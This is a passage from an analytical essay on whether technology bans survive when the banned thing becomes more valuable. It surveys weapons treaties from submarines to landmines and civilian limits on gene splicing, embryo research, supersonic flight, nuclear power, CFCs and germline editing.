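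The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and the London Protocol of 1936 required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to provide for the crew's safety. Surface warships could follow these rules. But the rules would have deprived submarines of most of their value, because a submarine that surfaced would lose its main advantage, concealment, and the merchant ship could ram it. Submarines also had no room for another ship's crew.

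Germany had already weighed such a rule in the First World War. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* and killed more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. After American protests, Germany ordered its captains in August not to sink passenger ships without warning. It alternated between attack and restraint through 1916. In January 1917, hoping to break the stalemate, it lifted the restrictions, and the United States declared war in April. The prospect of American entry into the war, the expected penalty in Becker's model, deterred Germany until its government decided that the gain was worth it.

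The later rules did not last long either. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered German submarines to obey them. Britain armed its merchant ships, which could also report a submarine's position by radio, and within weeks Germany permitted some attacks without warning. The United States, which had protested strongly in 1915, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

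### Germs and lasers

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and restricted American research on them to defence. The United States gave up little, because germs take days to disable an army and can spread to the attacker's own side, and because the country had nuclear weapons to deter a major attack. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

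While the Soviet Union was joining the convention, it was building a new and very large biological weapons programme, which it continued in secret into the 1990s. Soviet leaders evidently valued the weapons more than Nixon did. They also risked little by cheating, so even a small gain could justify it. Scharre and Lamberth still count the convention among the most successful weapons bans ever. That is fair if the aim was to keep germs off the battlefield, but the convention also banned development, and it failed to stop development in one of the two states that mattered most.

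Lasers that permanently blind people have never been as tempting to use as some other banned weapons. A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, banned lasers specifically designed to blind. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) calls this by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon, because no state had ever used such a laser in armed conflict.

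Armies gave up very little under this protocol. They may still use lasers to aim, even if these sometimes blind people by accident, and they may use "dazzlers" that blind an enemy temporarily. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post in Just Security, points out that they may even use a laser that burns its target to death. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the protocol as a model for banning other weapons before anyone deploys them. Crootof disagrees because other weapons lack most of the features that made this ban easy to keep. Blinding lasers have not become more valuable since 1995, so the protocol, like the cloning bans, has not tested premise 1.

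### Landmines after the invasion of Ukraine

Antipersonnel mines go on killing civilians long after a war ends. In 1997, after a campaign by private organisations, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa that banned making, storing and using them. By 2022, the treaty had 164 parties, which had disposed of more than 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The historian Bret Devereaux observes in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), on his blog ACOUP, that few of the states that expected to fight a conventional war had signed.

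Some states that had joined the Mine Ban Treaty later came to expect a war. Russia invaded Ukraine on a large scale in February 2022 and laid at least seven types of antipersonnel mine there. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed freedom to choose how to defend their territory. Finland announced in April that it would leave too. After the required six months' notice, the three Baltic states ceased to be parties on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Ukraine, which was already at war, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

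About 160 states stayed, but most of them face no threat of invasion and had no more reason to leave than before, so their staying is weak evidence of support for the ban. The six NATO members with a land border with Russia are a better test. All six had joined the treaty, and five left. Only Norway, whose border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic, stayed.

No other modern case fits premise 1 so well. The treaty played no part in making mines more valuable, and the members who gained most from mines were the ones who left. They left openly. Lawful withdrawal does a government much less harm than a secret violation, just as a large company will usually lobby to repeal a law before breaking it. Still, a country under threat may keep a ban for some time. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014, but Scharre and Lamberth cite a June 2022 Human Rights Watch report that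 found no credible evidence that Ukrainian forces had used antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch did report such use the following year.

### What happened when the value rose

The table puts the bans on weapons that later became more valuable, or seemed to, above the others.

| Ban | Value when adopted | What changed later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Very low | Engineers built aircraft that pilots could steer | Lapsed in 1905; most great powers refused the 1907 renewal |
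| Gas shells, 1899 | Unknown | Trench stalemate raised hopes of what gas could do | Failed in 1915 |
| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | Low for most members | Russia invaded Ukraine | Five members left by February 2026; about 160 stayed |
| Submarine attacks without warning, 1930 and 1936 | High | War broke out | Failed within weeks of the war's start |
| Chemical weapons, 1925 and 1993 | Modest | Armies became better protected | Mostly held, with use against weaker opponents |
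| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low for the United States, higher for the Soviet Union | Little | Almost no use, but a large secret programme |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Little | Held |

In two much older cases from Scharre and Lamberth, whether a ban on guns lasted also depended on whether guns became useful to the rulers. In 1523 Henry VIII of England forbade anyone with an income below £100 a year to own a gun, but when England went to war with France in 1543, he allowed every male aged 16 or over to have one. Japan's Tokugawa rulers effectively stopped the production of firearms for about 250 years, during which Japan had no powerful enemies and almost no battles in which guns would have helped.

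Expanding bullets, which flatten or open up inside the body and make a larger wound, are the best counterexample. The 1899 conference banned them in war, and armies have mostly complied for more than a century, even though the bullets are useful enough that police forces and hunters prefer them for stopping a target more reliably. Scharre and Lamberth call the ban largely successful, but the legal scholar Lena Trabucco cites it as an example of how fragile the laws of war are when enforcement is weak. The United States never accepted the ban and has used the bullets in some hostage rescues and counterterrorism operations. Breaking the ban would give an army only a small advantage, because an ordinary rifle bullet does most of what an army needs.

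### Value, horror and clear rules

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed more than forty attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They conclude that governments weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horror, and that value matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that have them will not give them up, because no other weapon does what they do. Scharre and Lamberth do not think value explains everything. Most states do without gas, even though it would still be useful in many wars, if only because soldiers in masks see, breathe and shoot less well.

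Whether a ban works also depends on how many states must agree, whether they can detect cheating and, above all, how simple the rule is. During the Second World War, Britain and Germany feared both gas and the bombing of their cities, but only the restraint on gas lasted. Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference using an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Both sides can recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, and a government can keep its gas away from the front. "Bomb only military targets" requires thousands of judgements by crews who could not aim accurately, and each mistake looks like a deliberate violation. The submarine rules had the same weakness, because they permitted submarines but forbade one way of using them.

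Negotiators can also make a ban easier to keep by exempting weapons that states value. The Ottawa treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines. The ban on cluster munitions (bombs that scatter smaller bombs) defines them so narrowly that Australia could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank charges. A ban with such exceptions can hold partly because it prohibits less than its name suggests, which is the problem Downs and colleagues raised about shallow treaties.

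The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and Sean Watts each listed features that help a ban succeed, and Crootof combined the lists into one of twelve features. Two directly concern usefulness. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective, and if an army can achieve much the same result by other means. It also helps if armies do not yet rely on the weapon, its effects are familiar, it is unlikely to upset the military or social order, and governments have regulated it or something similar before. Bans are more likely to work on weapons that cause needless suffering, cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, or have become notorious enough for people to campaign against them. The remaining features are commitment by governments, a clear and narrow rule, and violations that others can identify.

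Governments can also be reluctant to ban a weapon when they don't know how useful it will be, as Crozier and Mahan were. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) expects this uncertainty to make states resist a ban on weapons that choose their own targets.

These lists fit the record well, but they were drawn up from it. With twelve features and only a few dozen cases, many of which share several features, nobody can work out how much each feature matters. It is also easy to call a weapon ineffective once armies have stopped using it, even if, like gas in April 1915, it did not look ineffective at the time.

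The cases are also not a fair sample of weapons. Governments mostly propose to ban what they can do without, and other proposals tend to fail early. In 1899 Russia also wanted to limit the size and power of naval guns. A weaker French version, which would have ruled out only radical changes in design, received seven votes for, mostly from small powers, and seven against, mostly from large ones. The conference then only recommended further study. Because no ban was adopted, nobody counts this as a failed ban. The success rate of adopted treaties is therefore weak evidence of how a ban would fare on something that powerful states already want.

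The same two world wars also tested the rules on gas, bombing and submarines, so these cases are not independent. War makes a weapon more valuable and removes much of the penalty for using it, because a country has little trade or goodwill left to lose with an enemy it is already fighting. Some wartime bans may therefore have failed as much because the penalties were weaker as because the weapons were more valuable. The landmine withdrawals mostly avoid this problem, because the five states that withdrew were at peace and still had allies and reputations to consider.

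This sample cannot support an estimate of how likely a ban is to fail when a weapon becomes more valuable. But all three bans at the top of the table lost important members or collapsed, which contradicts the idea that value makes no difference. The sample includes no case in which states continued to forgo a banned weapon after it became much more valuable to them.

### Did armies give up gas because it was useless or because it was taboo?

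Advocates of bans cite chemical weapons most confidently, because armies kept huge stocks of them and almost never used them against each other. Devereaux argues that armies held back for practical reasons. Modern armies survive by hiding and dispersing, and they win by moving faster than the enemy can react. Lingering gas gets in the way of the army that released it. Protection is also cheap, at roughly $500 to $600 per soldier for a mask and suit, whereas no wearable gear protects against a one-ton bomb. In 1995, members of a cult released about five litres of the nerve agent sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway, where conditions were ideal for the attackers, and killed only 12 people.

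Devereaux argues that a ton of gas does less for an army than a ton of high explosive. British plans for a German invasion in the Second World War support this. Britain intended to use explosives against troops landing on the beaches and to save gas for the ports, where dock workers would have no protection.

Devereaux also notes that the United States and Russia refused to give up landmines or cluster munitions but set about destroying their chemical stocks. It is hard to see why conscience would lead them to give up one cruel weapon and keep the others. Devereaux concludes that governments can ban only weapons that have stopped being useful to the great powers, and that chemical warfare would "come screaming back" if someone invented an agent that defeated protective suits.

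The political scientist Richard Price defends the other explanation in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*. People denounced many new weapons as cruel or unfair and later accepted them, so Price asks why they never accepted gas. Part of his answer is that the 1899 declaration made gas a special category before anyone had used it, which gave later opponents a precedent. In The Week's *Chemical warfare*, Jonathan Tucker, who wrote a history of chemical weapons, traces the taboo further back, to an innate human aversion to poison. France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed not to use poisoned bullets as early as 1675.

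The taboo against gas has not protected everyone equally, as an unconditional taboo would. Zach Dorfman observes in Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018) that after the First World War the great powers stopped using gas on each other, and that the weaker people were, the more likely a state was to use it against them. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, when many Iranian soldiers lacked even rifles, and the Syrian government used it mostly against civilians. Devereaux's theory predicts this pattern because gas works best on people without masks. The theory that fear of retaliation restrains armies also predicts it. A taboo can explain the pattern only if it restrains some governments much less than others.

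But low usefulness is not a full explanation either. Armies usually drop obsolete weapons, such as the zeppelin bomber, without a treaty or inspections. Devereaux can reply that the great powers wanted to deny gas to smaller states for which it still had some use. Yet poorly equipped armies have fought many wars since 1945 against enemies with little protection, the conditions in which he says gas is worth having, and by his own account only a handful of countries have used it.

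Some of those armies could not make or buy gas. Others probably refrained because using it would have lost them foreign support and hurt their own soldiers' morale, and Devereaux acknowledges both effects. He suggests that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, gambled that gas would not further isolate his already isolated regime, and that a government more dependent on its allies might have decided differently. But the taboo itself causes much of this damage, since allies would not abandon a government for using an ordinary explosive. The taboo seems to have been strong enough to deter many governments from using a weapon of modest value, but nobody knows whether it would deter them from using a decisive one.

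## The record of civilian technologies

A government that keeps a weapons ban has to worry that an enemy will break it. Civilian technologies seldom cause that fear, so most people who want a banned one will probably try to change the rule openly. But the civilian record is harder to interpret in one respect, because a technology often becomes safer as it becomes more useful. A government may therefore lift a ban because the danger has passed, not because the technology has become useful.

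### Gene splicing

In 1973 the American biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer spliced foreign genes into a small ring of bacterial DNA, which bacteria then copied as they multiplied. Other biologists feared that someone would accidentally make a new germ. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off recombinant DNA experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. No law backed the request, but scientists seem to have followed it.

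The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. Scientists with NIH funding had to work in laboratories graded from P1, much like an ordinary laboratory, to P4, suitable for the deadliest germs. The guidelines also banned a few experiments and limited cultures to ten litres, far too little for industrial production.

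Commercial profit cannot explain the end of the moratorium, because there was little prospect of it at the time. Boyer and a partner founded Genentech, the first company devoted to the technique, more than a year after Asilomar. But a large commercial opportunity appeared while the guidelines were in force. Diabetics were injecting insulin from pigs and cattle, and several teams raced to make bacteria produce human insulin.

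The teams racing to clone the human insulin gene mostly obeyed the NIH guidelines, even when this set back their work. In 1977 a team in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a ring of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The scientists said they then destroyed the result and started again. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on the human gene to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because the guidelines required a P4 (maximum-containment) laboratory. Contamination spoiled the experiment, and the team cloned the rat gene again instead of the human one. Genentech won the race that year by building the human gene from chemicals, a method the strictest rules did not cover.

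The NIH greatly relaxed the guidelines from the start of 1979 and relaxed them further over the next few years. It also let the drug company Eli Lilly exceed the ten-litre limit to make insulin, which American regulators approved for sale in 1982.

By then biologists had good evidence that the danger was smaller than they had feared. At a meeting in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, the usual host for spliced genes, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into these bacteria and found that mice caught the virus far less easily from the bacteria than from the virus itself. The NIH kept tighter controls on toxin genes and dangerous germs, as it would if it were responding to risk. The exception for Lilly was a response to commercial value, but it covered bacteria that experts already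 thought harmless. Commercial value and lower risk both influenced the rule, but they came at the same time, so their timing doesn't show which mattered more.

### Growing embryos past 14 days

The 14-day limit on embryo research is easier to interpret, because the objection to growing embryos for longer is moral and no experiment has weakened it. Since 1990, British law has barred scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The primitive streak is a line of cells that marks where the body's long axis will be. Many other countries adopted the same limit.

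For most of its history the 14-day limit prevented nothing, because nobody knew how to keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days (Greely, *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, 2022). In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and stopped there because of the rule. Proposals to extend the limit soon followed. BioEdge reported that the IVF specialist Simon Fishel expected enormous medical benefits from a limit of about 28 days. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, who led the Cambridge work, also saw benefits, but wanted no change without agreement among scientists, ethicists and the public.

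The professional rule was the first to be relaxed. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, had listed growing human embryos beyond 14 days among its prohibited activities. In 2021 it removed this from the list, called for public discussion, and said that special review panels could consider such projects where the public supported them and the law allowed it.

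British law has not changed. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates the research, has recommended letting scientists apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days. Only Parliament can make that change, as BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* notes. The HFEA first proposed reforms to the law in 2023, and a later PoliticsHome article criticised the government for still not formally responding.

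On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, recommended a limit of 30 days. By day 30 the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, has closed and organs have begun to form. The council hopes that studying embryos between 14 and 30 days will lead to fewer miscarriages and more successful IVF. Each project beyond 14 days would have its own time limit, which the HFEA would approve and enforce.

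Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, drew much the same lesson from this history as critics of technology bans. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she said that the limit hindered scientists little or not at all when Britain adopted it, and that they began asking for an extension once they saw a way to go beyond it. She suggested that it may never have been a moral constraint, only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". She also noted that the scientists who promise benefits to patients stand to gain most directly.

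Norah Fogarty of King's College London, who supports the extension, replied in effect that the public wants it too, pointing to survey data and the 110-person citizens' summit that informed the review. But the campaign group Right To Life UK reports that most respondents to an earlier HFEA consultation opposed loosening the safeguards. Strong opponents may have been over-represented in that consultation, since people choose whether to respond. The members of the summit heard a good deal about the benefits before they gave their views.

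The pressure on this rule comes entirely from the value of the research. An embryo at 25 days is more developed than one at 13, so anyone who objected to the research in 1990 has at least as much reason to object now. Yet ten years after the technique came within a day or two of the limit, the law is intact and there is no sign of a British laboratory breaking it. One reason is that changing the law takes an Act of Parliament, though Parliament has loosened embryo law before, as it did for mitochondrial donation. Another is that the limit is the compromise that lets scientists experiment on embryos at all, so a laboratory that broke it would endanger the whole field. Scientists also have a partial substitute in model embryos, which they grow from stem cells without fertilising an egg. Greely separately suggests what limits these models need.

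### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that merge and reach the ground as a loud crack, called a sonic boom. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how people reacted to sonic booms in the 1960s and 1970s. The backlash was so strong that the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the country in 1973.

The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes repealing that ban, explains that the agency wanted to protect people from sonic booms and never objected to the speed itself. Researchers could not tell the agency how strong a boom people would accept, so it banned the speed that causes booms. It also foresaw that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it kept a permit system so that companies could try.

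The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land cost American industry little, because Congress had stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971. The cost fell mainly on the British and French makers and operators of Concorde, which flew to New York for over 25 years but had to slow to below the speed of sound before it reached the coast.

In February 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated a technique called *Mach cutoff*. At the right height and speed, and in the right weather, the atmosphere bends the aircraft's shock waves back upwards before they reach the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on civilian supersonic flight over land by 3 December 2025. The agency missed the deadline and published its proposal on 2 July 2026.

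The proposal would replace the limit on speed with a limit on pressure. A boom could add no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the air pressure at the ground, compared with about 2 pounds for Concorde. According to NASA's measurements, people hear a successful Mach cutoff flight as a low rumble at the level of background street noise.

The public had until 17 August 2026 to comment on the proposed rule. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the ban as still in force that month. Congress may also force the FAA to act. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* reports that the House passed a bill in March 2026 that would give the agency a year to remove the ban, and that a Senate committee approved a similar bill in July. Even if the ban were lifted, passengers would still have to wait for supersonic flights, because the FAA has yet to set noise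 limits for take-off and landing and does not expect this rule alone to lead anyone to apply for approval of a new airliner.

Quieter flight made repeal acceptable. The FAA writes that the concerns behind the 1973 ban "remain true today", and it would go on forbidding the thing that people complained about. Its proposal makes no allowance even for the softer "thump" that NASA designed its experimental X-59 aircraft to produce, unless the thump also stays under the limit. (A photograph in AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) shows the X-59 on a test flight that March.)

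The timing owes more to the expected value of supersonic flight. NASA had measured Mach cutoff flights in 2012, but the ban stayed unchanged until an American company wanted to sell supersonic aircraft. In the White House's 2025 order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, the president complained that the old rules weakened American competitiveness and gave up leadership to foreign adversaries. The FAA could quantify only about $2.4 million in savings, all from reduced paperwork and roughly two-thirds of it for industry. The larger value is still only hoped for, but that hope was enough to get the president to act on a fifty-year-old ban.

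### Large benefits that nobody took

Jeffrey Heninger's three case studies for AI Impacts concern technologies that people held back from even though the benefits looked very large. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these estimates of what restraint cost:

| Technology | Who was tempted | Estimated value forgone | What held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments |
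| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Challenge trials of covid vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards expect blame for harm but not for delay |

These are rough orders of magnitude. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), AI Impacts' longer study of nuclear power, puts the losses as high as tens of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of lives a year.

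Only some of this restraint came from bans. Italy outlawed nuclear power, but the United States kept licensing plants under safety rules that, according to AI Impacts, made them ten times as expensive to build. Researchers could deliberately infect volunteers in challenge trials if an ethics board agreed, and they ran at least 60 such trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018. Yet nobody tested a covid vaccine this way until several had already been approved by the usual route. No general law stopped governments from trying to cool the planet.

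The estimates also depend on what would have happened without the restraint. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* (Noahpinion) that nuclear power never became much cheaper, while solar power and batteries improved enormously. If so, countries that rejected reactors gave up less than supporters of nuclear power think. AI Impacts would answer that regulation and protest kept reactors expensive. But construction costs also rose in France, which built dozens of reactors with strong government support, though they rose much less than in the United States.

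AI Impacts' own main doubt is whether any single actor could have collected the gain. Nuclear power would save lives mostly by reducing the coal smoke people breathe, and an electricity company cannot charge them for that. Cases like this may therefore show a society forgoing a large benefit that no one in it was strongly tempted to pursue.

The doubt is weaker for geoengineering. AI Impacts estimates that it would cost no more than $10 billion a year and puts the benefit at $1 trillion a year or more. A country that received 2% of the lowest estimate would gain $20 billion a year, so it would come out ahead even if it paid the whole cost. But most of that benefit is decades away. AI Impacts is not surprised that nobody has acted yet, because geoengineering would work within months or years of starting and the worst damage from warming is still to come. A government therefore loses little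 by waiting, which makes geoengineering more like human cloning than the trillion-dollar estimate suggests.

Governments are also a partial exception to the doubt about who gains. A health ministry's job is to save lives, whether or not it can charge for doing so, and AI Impacts notes that governments already pay for research into solar power and obesity for the public benefit. During the pandemic, governments had strong reasons to want a vaccine even a month sooner. Their failure to press for challenge trials is the best evidence in the three studies that an ethical norm can outweigh a very large gain, though officials may have doubted that the trials would save that much time.

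### Nuclear bans when electricity became scarce

Demand for nuclear power has risen since Heninger chose his cases. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 drove up gas and electricity prices across Europe. American technology companies then sought electricity for their data centres, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) names them among the major backers of new nuclear plants. Neither change was related to the bans, and existing reactors had not suddenly become safer.

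Several governments have repealed, loosened or begun to reconsider bans on nuclear power. In May 2025 the Belgian parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law. The same year, the Swiss government proposed ending a ban on new reactors that voters had approved in 2017, the Italian government approved a draft law to bring nuclear power back, and Denmark began to reconsider its 1985 policy against it. Illinois legislators voted in 2023 to exempt small reactors from the state's 1987 ban on new ones, and in 2025 to allow large ones as well.

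Other bans held. Germany was due to close its last three reactors at the end of 2022, during its worst energy crisis in decades. The government kept them running for another three and a half months, then shut them down. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum that August, about three-quarters of those who voted wanted to restart it if it proved safe, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Austria finished building a reactor in the 1970s, voted in 1978 not to switch it on, and has never run it.

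The record of weapons bans contains no case in which the forbidden thing became much more valuable and the ban held. Germany's nuclear phase-out comes close to such a case, and it weakens the claim that a rise in value always defeats a ban. But the three reactors supplied only about 6% of the country's electricity, and Germany could burn more coal and import gas by ship. The Greens, a party with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, also ran the energy ministry. The reactors might have stayed open if the substitutes had been worse or a different coalition had governed.

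Repealing a ban does not always get the technology built either. The companies that want electricity from new American nuclear plants are seldom located near them. The Carnegie Endowment warns that nearby communities would bear the risks but receive limited economic benefits, and that their opposition could still obstruct construction.

### CFCs and their substitutes

AI Impacts lists CFCs as a plausible case of people resisting the temptation to use a technology, but it has not investigated the case. The history of CFCs suggests that the temptation to use them shrank as the bans became stricter.

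In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Four years later the United States banned them in most spray cans, where manufacturers could easily use another gas or a simple pump. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam, and makers of those products kept using them. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed further limits and scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980, since nobody would buy a more expensive gas while CFCs were legal.

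In 1986 DuPont dropped its opposition and supported an international limit on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As substitutes improved, governments tightened the limits considerably, and by 1996 rich countries had stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses. Asthma inhalers were an exception until drug companies developed another propellant.

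Each improvement in the substitutes reduced the temptation to cheat. The threat of a ban also helped create those substitutes by assuring chemical companies of a market. The CFC case shows that governments can ban a very useful product if a lawful replacement is on the way, but not that a ban can hold when breaking it becomes more valuable, because the value of breaking this one was falling.

Some people cheated where a price difference remained. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, when a tax and a shrinking supply had made legal CFCs expensive. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported large new emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. They later traced much of the gas to eastern China, where some factories had gone back to using it because it was cheaper. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The ban still held, helped by scientists who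 could detect cheating by sampling the air thousands of miles away.

### Which cases people remember

Arguments about technology bans tend to rely on the same few examples, some of them doubtful. Sandberg notes that discussions of successful bans often mention China's restrictions on sea trade between 1371 and 1727 and the Ottoman Empire's supposed ban on printing for about three centuries. The aim and severity of China's policy changed repeatedly. The evidence for a comprehensive Ottoman ban is scant, and Europeans may have exaggerated it to explain why the empire seemed backward.

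Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has tried to widen the sample by collecting about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Maas cautioned that many cases needed much more investigation and that the ratings of how strongly people held back were subjective.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas's Verfassungsblog essay on the project, includes some little-known examples. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each gave up on "death dust", radioactive material for scattering over an enemy. For centuries people in England neglected mechanical sawmills, despite their usefulness, because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

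Maas argues that cases of restraint are easy to miss because abandoned proposals get much less attention than terrible weapons that were built. Maas also argues that when a government turns down a promising technology because of the risk or a treaty, later observers often assume that the technology could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have rushed to develop it. If Maas is right, the critics underestimate how often people choose to forgo promising technologies, and they may be making that mistake when they explain away each case.

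Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine, but petrol cars also had a much longer range. People may have dropped many of the technologies on the list because something else worked better. Few of the entries involve a ban, and even fewer involve a ban on a technology that later became more valuable.

A longer list of this kind also cannot show how common restraint is, because it leaves out the technologies that people went ahead with. A list of 160 cases of restraint would cover half of 320 comparably tempting technologies but only 1% of 16,000, and nobody knows how many there were. One part of Maas's survey avoids this problem by counting all the nuclear weapons programmes that got under way or received serious consideration. There were between 31 and 38, and governments abandoned most of them. That is an impressive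 rate for so powerful a weapon, but some of the governments, such as those of South Korea and Taiwan, had American protection as a substitute and gave up their programmes under American pressure.

The civilian record is also skewed toward famous cases. Gene splicing, the 14-day limit and supersonic flight attract attention because someone changed the rules or is trying to, while journalists have little reason to cover a restriction that everyone still obeys. A fairer study would list all the bans in force on a given date and track what happened to each, much as Freitas-Groff tracked close referendums whether they passed or failed.

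Sandberg's survey partly addresses this problem because it includes both successes and failures, although its examples are still a selection. None of the bans it covers was completely effective, but it suggests that bans can work when few people want the technology, when using it takes large and visible equipment, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. Bans tend to fail under the opposite conditions. Sandberg attributes the success of the bans on human cloning simply to very low demand.

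Online gambling shows how far good enforcement can make up for strong demand. Millions of Americans wanted to gamble online, but in 2006 Congress barred banks and card companies from handling payments to illegal gambling sites. Determined gamblers found ways round the law, but Sandberg credits it with preventing the growth of a large market aimed at Americans. Pressure for legal betting continued. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a separate federal law that had kept most states from legalising sports betting, and within a few years most states had legalised it.

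## Human cloning and germline editing: the laws and their cost so far

Sandberg attributes the success of the cloning bans to very low demand. That may also explain the bans on germline editing, but the level of demand can be stated more exactly. The rules also differ in strictness. Some threaten prison, some are guidelines with no penalty, and the American ban is a clause in a budget that Congress has to pass again every year.

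### Which countries forbid germline editing, and how

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries, more than twice as many as any earlier study. Seventy-eight had a policy on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none permitted it. Seventy prohibited it outright, five prohibited it with possible exceptions, and three had policies that were hard to classify.

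Laws are looser on editing embryos that will stay in the laboratory. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, 11 of the countries surveyed permit this research, 23 prohibit it and 56 have no policy on it. Scientists already have uses for edited embryos, so the difference fits premise 1, although looser laws would make sense simply because no child is at risk. Scientists in several countries can therefore legally work on making editing accurate enough for a safe pregnancy.

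Two of the survey's four authors work for the Center, which campaigns against germline editing and takes the count as a sign that a global agreement is within reach. But the count combines laws with guidelines, which are harder to enforce and easier to change. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports an older survey of 39 countries that counted them separately. It found 25 countries with a ban in legislation and four (China, India, Ireland and Japan) with a ban only in guidelines.

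Many of the prohibitions also share one source, the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights. It opened for signature in 1997 and binds 29 European countries. Article 13 allows doctors to change the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". Because the rule depends on the aim, it prohibits editing an embryo to prevent a fatal disease but not a cancer treatment that accidentally alters a patient's sperm.

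A government that wanted to permit such editing would have to get Article 13 amended or leave the convention. Leaving takes only about three months' notice, but the government would also be withdrawing from the convention's rules on consent to treatment, medical research and the sale of organs. Britain never signed the convention and relies on its own law.

Some countries treat germline editing as a crime. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 carries up to five years in prison, and *Comparative analysis of regulations and studies on stem cell therapies* notes that South Korea's Bioethics Act also allows prosecution. Canada's law carries up to ten years and forbids altering an embryo in a way that descendants could inherit, even if no one intends to implant it. *Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act*, an article that argues for reforms to help research, lists embryo-editing experiments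 in China, Britain, Sweden and the United States that Canadian scientists could not legally repeat. Because the ban covers research as well as reproduction, more people have a reason to want it changed.

### The American budget rider

The United States has no statute against germline editing. Since fiscal 2016 Congress has instead attached a condition, known as a *rider*, to the annual bill that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The House Appropriations Committee (2026) put the latest version in section 734 of its bill for fiscal 2027. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money to acknowledge any application for a clinical trial that involves creating or modifying an embryo to carry a heritable genetic change, and it treats any such application as never received.

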